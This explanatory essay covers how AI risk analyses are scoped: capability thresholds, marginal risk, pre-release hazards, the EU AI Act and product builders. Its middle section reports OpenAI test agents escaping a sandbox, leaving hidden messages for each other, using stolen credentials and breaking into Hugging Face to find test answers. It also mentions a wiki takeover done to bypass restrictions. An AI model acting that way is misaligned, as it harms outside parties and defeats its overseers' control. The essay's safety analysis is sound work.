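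In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as having it reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that the tests had seriously understated the models' abilities, but attackers could have used both techniques without special skill.

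Small tests can also mislead. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (three divided by the sample size, as before), which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

When tests cannot settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to act as if it does. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. After further tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Waiting for proof would have delayed the announcement by more than three weeks.

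Anthropic had the same difficulty with automated research. In February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements when the threshold is not numerical. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one exercise, teams of specialists used the model on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for new weapons, but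 asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The question is reasonable, because a threshold does little to constrain a company if the company decides what counts as crossing it after seeing the results.

A numerical threshold does not always solve the problem either. One way to cross Anthropic's research threshold is for AI progress to run at double its usual rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (a measure combining computing power and efficiency), a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the overall trend has to speed up. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI's help, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed,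 because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate.

METR has estimated that AI already speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites that figure and disputes Anthropic's decision that the new model had not crossed the research threshold. METR's estimate and Anthropic's decision could both be right, since a boost to research is a different quantity from a rise in the overall trend. But a reader who sees "1.9" beside "double" might well think they measure the same thing.

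### When someone adds a tool, or the harm needs no special ability

Even a thorough test can go out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so this ability depends on the model's tools as well as the model itself.

For the second step of the argument to hold, the model must therefore lack the ability now and still lack it with any tool that someone is likely to connect. A model that cannot plan a chemical synthesis might manage it next year if a product builder links it to specialised chemistry software, even though the model and the developer's test result would be unchanged.

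Developers can test with the best tools available and retest later. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports at least every six months, which gives it a regular opportunity to retest. Between reports, it promises a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A powerful new tool from another company is not a listed trigger.

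Other harms, such as the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose of paracetamol, can occur without the model having any advanced ability. Capability thresholds suit harms that grow with a model's ability, so they are of little use for errors, biased decisions or a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot.

Heavy reliance can also make a modest ability dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage requires only a "moderate capacity" for independent action and deception, provided that people depend heavily on the AI and give it extensive access. This is sensible, since a moderately capable model with extensive access can do more damage than a highly capable one without it. But to apply the threshold, an analyst has to find out how people use the model, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

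### Marginal risk: compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline. If criminals can already write convincing phishing emails with a free model, a second model that writes them equally well adds very little risk. Focusing on marginal risk keeps developers from spending effort on dangers they cannot change, such as those posed by information already available in libraries.

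Which harms a framework covers depends partly on the baseline it compares the model with. Some baselines are fixed. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its threshold on new weapons. Other baselines change over time because the developer compares its model with whatever competitors have already released.

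A moving baseline can hide a large rise in total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 1%, and that ten developers then each release a model that adds half a percentage point. Each developer compares its model with the world the day before its release and truthfully reports an increase of 0.5 points. After ten releases the chance is 6%, but no developer has reported a large increase. If the tenth developer had used the world before the first release as its baseline, it would have reported an increase of five points.

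Developers can also end up using each other's weaknesses to excuse their own. Suppose two companies have equally weak filters against misuse. If only one improves its filter, attackers switch to the other company's model, so each company can correctly say that its own weakness adds almost no risk. But if both improved their filters, attackers would have no easy alternative. Analyzing each company's marginal risk separately therefore misses the risk that the two weak filters create together.

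Companies have a serious argument for using marginal risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It has therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

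Anthropic sets some limits on the marginal-risk argument. It must estimate the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and must admit when a model poses a significant risk even if its share of the total is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk when the industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its competitors compare and what it did to warn the public. Where the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

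OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The announcement is a real check, but the other conditions are weaker. Ten companies could each judge in turn that their own change adds no meaningful risk, even if the changes together do, and it is easy to be more protective than a very careless developer.

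A hazard analysis can use marginal risk safely if it also gives the absolute risk, names the baseline and dates it. The date matters because "no worse than existing models" will mean something different every few months, whereas someone can later check a claim such as "no worse than models available in November 2026".

### The case for a short list, and a check on it

All three companies defend their narrow scope as a way to focus on the most important risks. In a post that accompanied its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind (2025) says it wants to address risks in proportion to their severity and reserve the most rigorous governance for critical threats. OpenAI promises a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and points to its Usage Policy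 and its research on social effects for other risks.

There are good reasons to focus on a few severe harms. Expert testers are scarce, and a company that gave every harm the same attention would have less time for the worst. Some harms are also harder to reverse than others. If a chatbot gives poor advice about a refund, the company can read the complaints and correct it, but it can't rely on trial and error to learn how to prevent an engineered pandemic. A short list is also easier for a board to remember when a release is running late.

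The defence holds only if other policies really do cover the rest. One way to check is to look at a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 dates from 1 September. The part based on the Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of misalignment. Outside it, Anthropic also assessed:

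- cyber abilities, which were the strongest of any model it had released
- responses to requests in areas that its Usage Policy covers
- the wellbeing of users
- bias and integrity

The card for the 5.2 models followed in November. According to Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, it also covers topics outside the policy, including influence campaigns, honesty, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), and the model's welfare. Manipulation therefore gets some testing under another heading, although Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for it.

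On this evidence, Anthropic does look at other harms, as it claims, but it is less clear what a bad result would lead to. For new biological weapons, its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the ability that would cross the threshold and the protections that should follow. On its standard safety tests for Usage Policy areas, wellbeing and bias, Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with its predecessor, and released the model. That may have been the right decision, but the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no level at which those results would have delayed the release.

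Anthropic has no cyber threshold in the policy, but it blocks some risky cyber requests in Fable 5.1 and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. It accepted that its filters would also stop some harmless work. A harm can therefore receive strong safeguards without being on the policy's list, but if Anthropic later relaxes those safeguards, outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

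Anthropic ran these tests on its own versions of the model, so the scores don't show how a chatbot built on Fable 5.1 would behave after a pharmacy chain added its own instructions and stock database.

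## Choosing the stages: hazards that arise before release

A hazard analysis that begins at a model's release leaves out the months the developer spent training and testing it, when staff may already have begun to rely on it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before the public could try it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

The months before release can be risky because an unreleased model often has fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Developers switch off filters to measure what the model can do, and they may not have finished training it to refuse dangerous requests. The model also runs on the company's own computers, close to source code, passwords and the weights of other models. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level.

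### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The models, running as agents, got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were looking for answers to the test.

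A research model that OpenAI kept for internal use was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the research model a "prototype that was not intended for release". An analysis limited to models intended for release would have excluded it.

The break-in affected several groups:

- **Hugging Face.** Agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.
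- **Users of Hugging Face and other services.** Agents found some users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used them.
- **A customer of Modal, a cloud company.** Agents took control of part of the customer's application and used it as a base for later attacks.
- **OpenAI itself.** Agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

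The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour could have done much more harm inside a hospital or a power grid.

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of the company's statement. Some cases did not involve break-ins, such as those in which agents posted unwanted material on other people's websites or sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe case the company has identified.

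### Which assumption failed

OpenAI's tests depended on the assumption that whatever a model did in the sandbox would stay there. If that had been true, Hugging Face would have been part of the surroundings, and OpenAI could have switched off safeguards at little risk to anyone else. OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off, since a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack, but doing so left the sandbox's isolation as nearly the only protection.

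OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring while studying this incident. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

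OpenAI also assumed that its agents would work separately, but agents on different tasks found a way to leave messages for each other, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. This makes a large test riskier than a series of small ones. If each of the main test's 898 tasks gave an agent a hypothetical, independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one agent would succeed would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸, or about 59%. Once agents can exchange messages, one that succeeds can tell all the others how.

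The test itself gave the agents a reason to keep looking. It included 198 tasks, about 22% of the total, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of the 198 may have had no solution. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their environment instead of doing the task.

One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the shared messages and reaching the internet. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team closed the routes it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. The research model had trained while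 the first board existed, so repairing the environment did not undo what the model had learned in it.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

In STPA's terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. A control diagram drawn around the test would have included a line from the team that saw the problem in May to someone with authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

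### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

Article 3 of the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), by the legal writer Zhang Ying, finds that these definitions together leave a gap, because the duties to document, test and secure a model, and to report serious incidents, seem to depend on a release that a research model may never have. OpenAI's description of its model as a prototype fits the exclusion closely.

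Andrš (2026) takes the opposing view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the online journal Lawfare. She argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public, so developers cannot assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it. She considers the question especially important for AI that helps build its successors, because much of that work happens inside the developer.

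Recital 97 partly supports her. It exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission (2025) followed this approach in its guidelines on model developers' duties. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal uses, as well as apps and downloads.

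Weil, another law firm, starts from the opposite position but accepts these conditions. It answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, but then says that a company becomes a provider if the model is essential to a product or affects individuals. A model that decides which ChatGPT accounts to suspend would be a plausible example, even if customers never used it directly.

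A second argument for coverage is that the duties in Article 55 extend to risks from a model's development. The Code of Practice also calls for assessment throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points during training. These provisions make little sense if nothing before release matters. But a sceptic can reply that they only require developers to start early with models on their way to market, and so create no duties for a prototype that will stay in the laboratory.

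Pistillo's memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, sets out four ways internal use could fall within the Act under Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. It also checks each against the exceptions for research. One exception covers research, testing and development before a product or model reaches the market, but does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". The Act describes such testing as a temporary trial of a product for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The Hugging Face agents reached the real world, but their accidental escape fits this description poorly.

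The exclusion is probably stronger for a prototype that a company only trains and tests than for a model that staff use every day to build and run products, because their work may well be essential to a service that others buy. No court has decided the point, and the argument from Recital 97 also has limits, because recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles.

### The separate dispute over reporting

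Even if the Act covers a model, its developer has to report only "serious incidents". The Act's definition of these focuses on serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure, and copying a company's private code does not clearly meet it. The Code specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which its signatories are expected to report, normally within five days of learning about them.

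Commentators disagree about whether Europe's reporting rules covered the Hugging Face incident. Constantin wrote in Lawfare in August that the rules might not cover the model that did most of the work. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also in Lawfare, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI told the AI Office about it.

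GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in. If it counted as a model on the market, OpenAI had a reason to report the break-in regardless of the prototype's legal status. If an unreleased model broke in alone, it would be harder to determine whether the developer had to report it, even though the break-in could do just as much damage.

Whether a company discloses an incident can depend on how it classifies it. In another case, earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports the company's explanation that it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and disclosed it quickly, but classed the wiki case as misalignment, similar to behaviour it had already described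 in public. The wiki's owners would have needed to know under either classification. OpenAI also said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour during training and testing, and that its own disclosure practices need to expand.

### What the Commission has asked

The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Those powers include evaluating models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews saw the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

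In its follow-up questions in November, the Commission asked the two companies about changes to their risk assessments. According to Uuk, it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in its security and safety practices. Another question was about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission's questions about past incidents suggest that it does not regard a developer's internal testing as a purely private matter, though they do not settle whether the Act covered the models involved. A developer that had left testing out of its risk assessment would find it awkward to explain what it had changed in its testing.

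### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of the most advanced models and deal with internal use more directly than the EU does.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The same figures, after amendments (the bill passed in 2025 said 100 people) | Close to California's |
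| Internal use | Large developers' safety frameworks must cover it, and they must send the state summaries of their assessments | Large developers' safety frameworks must cover it | Developers must assess the risks from it |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

California lists three kinds of incident: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyber-attack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Harm must therefore arise in one of these ways as well as exceed the threshold. If an unreleased model told clinic staff the wrong doses and 60 patients died, the deaths would exceed the threshold but match none of the listed kinds.

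For harms that do match, SB 53's threshold of 50 people is lower than the thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the law can require OpenAI to consider attacks that its own framework leaves out.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes risks that arise before release. The law also requires large developers to consider the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Huxiu points out that SB 53 counts the computation used in retraining towards its threshold, and that the Illinois law lists development among the activities that trigger regulation. But Huxiu adds that the main disclosure duties still apply at deployment, and that the law controls the earlier stages only indirectly, through risk assessments and audits.

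It is unclear whether California law would require a developer to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died, and the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it is debatable whether escaping a sandbox counts as deceiving the developer. So a developer could have a legal duty to plan for this kind of event without a clear duty to report it.

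### What to add when the boundary starts at training

Moving the start of the analysis back to training mainly adds four parts of the developer's operation, which the developer largely controls. The analyst does not need to repeat the whole study for every early version of a model.

The test environment comes first. The analyst should write down what keeps the model in, then ask what would happen if that failed while the usual safeguards were off. For the computer-using model from the EU example, a useful entry might read:

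> We assume the model cannot reach the internet during hacking tests. If it does, the reasoning monitor should alert the duty engineer, who can stop every run without asking permission. We last tested both the isolation and the alert on 3 November.

The analysis should also cover tests run by others and tasks with no solution, for which the model should have an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI has described incidents with its models in evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security company. The Institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The EU's Code gives outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, so a developer needs to know how those evaluators will contain the model.

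Outside services are easy to miss because they do not look like part of a test. A model may need to download software, search the web or use a cloud account, and each connection leads to systems that belong to someone else. The analyst can list every service the model is allowed to reach and every service it could reach if one control failed. The developer should know whom to call at each one. OpenAI controls what its tests connect to and how quickly it warns the owners, which is enough under STPA's rule to put a connection to Hugging Face inside the boundary, even though OpenAI cannot control Hugging Face's servers.

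The analysis should examine staff access as carefully as customer access. An engineer who lets an unreleased model work through a backlog of repairs overnight may give it permissions that no customer would get, and the company may have no record of the arrangement. The analysis should identify who can use the model, with which accounts and data, who monitors it, and who can remove its access, including at weekends.

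The hardest stage to include is the model's use in building other models. Apollo Research considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses a developer can make of an internal model. A model might write the next model's training tasks, grade its answers or change the code of the sandbox that will hold it. If it grades cheating generously, the next model may learn to cheat, and nobody will see the result until much later. The analyst should record which models helped to make which others, and assign at least some of the grading and security checks to people or to a model that had no part in the work. When a fault turns up in one model, the developer can use that record to find the others it needs to retest.

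## Scoping a product built on someone else's model

A product builder knows its customers but has seen little of the work that went into the model. Suppose a small software company rents access to a model and builds an office assistant that drafts letters, summarises contracts and can rank job applications. The company needs to know which of the developer's findings still hold inside its product and which hazards it has to look for itself.

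### Parts made before anyone knows the car

Carmakers have the same problem with parts they buy from suppliers. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part before it knows which vehicle the part will go into. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context".

The supplier starts by assuming what the vehicle will be like. For a steering chip, it might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes, and that the chip will never get hotter than 125°C. It works out what the chip must do to keep the steering safe under those conditions and designs it to do that. The supplier then gives the carmaker the chip and a list of the conditions, called the assumptions of use, and the carmaker must check each one against the real vehicle. If the vehicle has no restart circuit, the carmaker can add one or ask for a different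 chip. Either way, someone must work out what else the change affects.

Even a simple part is hard to analyse for hazards when it can be used in many designs. McDermid or a colleague advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. They found dealing with this variety more complex than analysing one actual design.

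The developer of a language model faces far more variety than that, but it can at least list the conditions under which it got its results, such as whether it tested the model only in English, with a filter running, or with a person approving each action. The office-assistant company could then compare that list with its own product and see where the conditions differ.

### Ariane 5 and the unchecked assumption

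The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number stayed well below that on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. The number exceeded the maximum, the conversion failed, and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that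 the force of the air tore it apart.

The engineers knew that such conversions could fail. They protected four of the seven at risk and left three alone because they reasoned that those three values had physical limits or a wide safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. But the source code did not record this reasoning, the requirements for the reused unit left out Ariane 5's flight path, and nobody tested the unit along that path before launch. The routine had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because Ariane 4 had once needed it to restart a countdown halted late.

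No part had broken, but engineers could have found the fault through analysis alone by checking Ariane 4's assumptions against Ariane 5's flight path. The office-assistant company would find a similar check harder, because a model's limits are rarely a single number like 32,767.

A product builder could repeat the backup's failure by using a second copy of the model to check the first one's rankings, since both copies are likely to misread the same application. McDermid and colleagues raise this problem with proposals to use one AI to check another. They think the two could fail together unless the checker is a different model trained on different data.

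### Joining model tests to product hazards

McDermid and colleagues call the developer's work "upstream" safety and the product builder's "downstream" safety. The developer tests what a model can do, with no particular use in mind, while the product builder starts from a hazard in a particular setting and traces its causes. For example, the same humanoid robot needs a gentle grip in a care home, but in a factory it mainly needs a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch it off.

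They propose joining the two through "deviation classes", general ways that models depart from what people want. The classes would come from developers' tests and academic research. Product analysts would then use guidewords, like those in a Hazard and Operability Study, to work out how each class could appear in their product.

A well-known problem is that AI often does worse on data unlike its training data. For a self-driving car trained in France and sold in Germany, an analyst would ask whether the two countries' road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

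The office-assistant company could do the same with language models' tendency to misreport documents. Under "omission", the assistant leaves out one of an applicant's qualifications. Under "commission", it credits someone with a qualification they never claimed. Under "other than", it attaches one person's experience to another. The developer may publish a single score for summary accuracy, but each of these errors harms a different person and needs a different check.

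McDermid and colleagues also sketch a layered safety case. An argument about the general-purpose model supports one about the model adapted for a specific purpose, which supports one about the whole product. That argument supports an ethical one about whether to use the product. If the builder gives the model a store of documents to consult, the argument that this is safe belongs in the second layer.

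Safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas McDermid and colleagues cite tests in which tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded. If the assistant misreads one application in 100, and an independent check misses one in 100 of those errors, one application in 10,000 would still go wrong, which is 100 times the engineers' target. That rate may be tolerable for sorting letters but not for setting a drug dose.

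The proposal is an outline for research. McDermid and colleagues call deviation classes speculative, because it is easier to define a deviation for a valve than for a model with no fixed task. They also think classical safety analysis, which people mostly do by hand, can't keep up with the number of AI products or the pace of change. But a builder can already apply the guidewords, in an afternoon, to any failures the model's developer reports.

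### What the developer has to tell the builder

Article 53 of the EU AI Act entitles product builders to some of the information they need. A developer must give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum information required, though the developer may protect its trade secrets.

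| What the builder needs to know | What Article 53 and Annex XII provide | What it may still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the model suits | The tasks the developer intends, the kinds of product it can go into, and the acceptable use policy | Whether it is good enough at ranking applications |
| How it fails | A "good understanding" of its limitations, with no required list of failures | Error rates for the builder's own task, languages and users |
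| What the test results depend on | No specific item | Which filters, instructions and tools were in place |
| What it learned from | The type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it | Whether the data suits the people the product affects |
| How to connect it | The technical means of integration, the formats, and the maximum input size | What happens when a connected tool returns something false or hostile |
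| What will change | Up-to-date documentation | Whether the developer will give notice before it replaces the model |

The third row covers what went wrong with Ariane 5. A developer could meet every item in Annex XII without telling the builder that its results depended on a filter. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models record such assumptions for the AI Office, not for the builder.

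A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the Annex XII information unless the model has systemic risk. Those building products on the model can run any test they like on the weights, which makes up for some of the missing information, but they won't learn from this what the training data contained.

Builders of high-risk products, such as software that sorts job applications, will have a stronger claim on their suppliers. Article 25(4) requires builder and supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, added AI models to the supplies that need such an agreement. The exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models.

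The right to an agreement does not guarantee good terms, because a company with six staff has little hope of changing a large developer's standard contract. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, also points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. For example, the office assistant might reach the model through a cloud company, which may know no more about the developer's tests than the builder does.

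### Intended purpose decides which rules apply

The law treats a product as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. A product is also high-risk if it needs an outside assessment and is either a type of product that EU law already regulates or a safety component of one. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, includes AI in robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and CV sorting among its examples.

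The product's intended purpose largely settles the question, and the Act takes that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The intended purpose also affects how far the builder's hazard analysis must reach. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk product to identify the foreseeable risks of using it for its intended purpose and to assess the risks from foreseeable misuse. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or better information for users. This limit is close to STPA's rule of drawing the boundary around what someone can control.

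A builder could save itself a lot of work by describing its product narrowly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this. If a builder presents a product as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product's intended purpose would include those uses, making it high-risk. This applies especially when the uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the product can do.

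Adding a line to the terms of service would not be enough either. Suppose the office-assistant company advertises help "for every department", shows a recruiter ranking applicants in its demonstration video, and forbids use in recruitment on page 14 of its terms. Under the draft, the product would be high-risk because the company promotes the use it claims to exclude. To exclude recruitment properly, the company would have to drop the video and state the limit clearly in all its materials. Making the assistant refuse to rank people would further strengthen its case.

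This approach blurs the draft's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use outside that purpose. If the builder presents the product broadly, a foreseeable high-risk use falls inside the intended purpose, even if the builder never wanted it. This is sensible, because otherwise builders who described their products least carefully would have the lightest duties. But it also means that a more capable model can widen a product's legal purpose by making more uses feasible.

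Under Article 6(3), some listed uses are not high-risk, for instance when the AI does only a narrow procedural task. Sorting applications by date might qualify, but ranking the applicants would not, because a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before launch. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

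The European Commission published the draft guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A builder would still be unwise to ignore them, because its supervising authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

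### Products made of several agents

Suppose the company splits its recruitment feature among four agents. The first collects applications, the second extracts each person's qualifications, the third scores them, and the fourth emails the people who did not make the shortlist. The first two look like clerical tools on their own, but the four agents together determine who gets an interview.

*Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, says the European Commission's draft also deals with "complex or agentic systems". The draft's general principles contain no separate test for them, so a builder has to apply the ordinary test of intended purpose. The safest reading applies this test to the assembled product, because the customer is buying help with recruitment rather than four unrelated tools. On that reading, the company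 could not avoid the high-risk rules by playing down what each agent does.

The July amendments add agentic AI to the list of technologies that outside assessors use to describe their expertise, but they too contain no rule for classifying a product with several agents.

A hazard analyst has another reason to treat the four agents as one product. The second agent might read a career break as missing experience. The third would then correctly follow its instructions and give the applicant a low score, and the fourth would email a rejection before anyone had reviewed the application. An analyst who drew a boundary around each agent would find at most one small error, and would miss the lack of a human check between the score and the email.

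### Does a general-purpose product have a purpose?

In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, written while the law was still in draft, Boine and Rolnick (2023) argue that intended purpose is a poor foundation for regulating these systems. They explain that EU product law matches safety requirements to use, and give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics for reinforcing or draining ground. A manufacturer knows whether it is making a fabric to go under a road or into a dam, and must meet a different standard for each.

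The high-risk rules also assume that a product's purpose is decided before its design. For example, the right training data depends on which people the product will affect, and the accuracy it needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance whom the model will affect or what will happen when it is wrong.

Boine and Rolnick doubt that customers can fill the gap. A town council that wanted to use a general chatbot for a high-risk task would need access to the training data, documentation of the model, and often the skill to retrain it. They foresee three possible outcomes: customers break the law, nobody uses general-purpose AI for high-risk tasks, or customers do the expensive work themselves. They think the last is unlikely for local public bodies.

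They also object that harm occurs outside the listed uses. Lawyers have filed briefs containing court cases that a chatbot invented, and a chatbot falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. Neither example involved an official using AI to make a decision about someone.

In May 2022, the EU's Council proposed letting a provider avoid most high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick objected that providers would do just that. This is the objection the 2026 draft guidelines handle best, because under them an exclusion alone would not be enough to avoid those duties.

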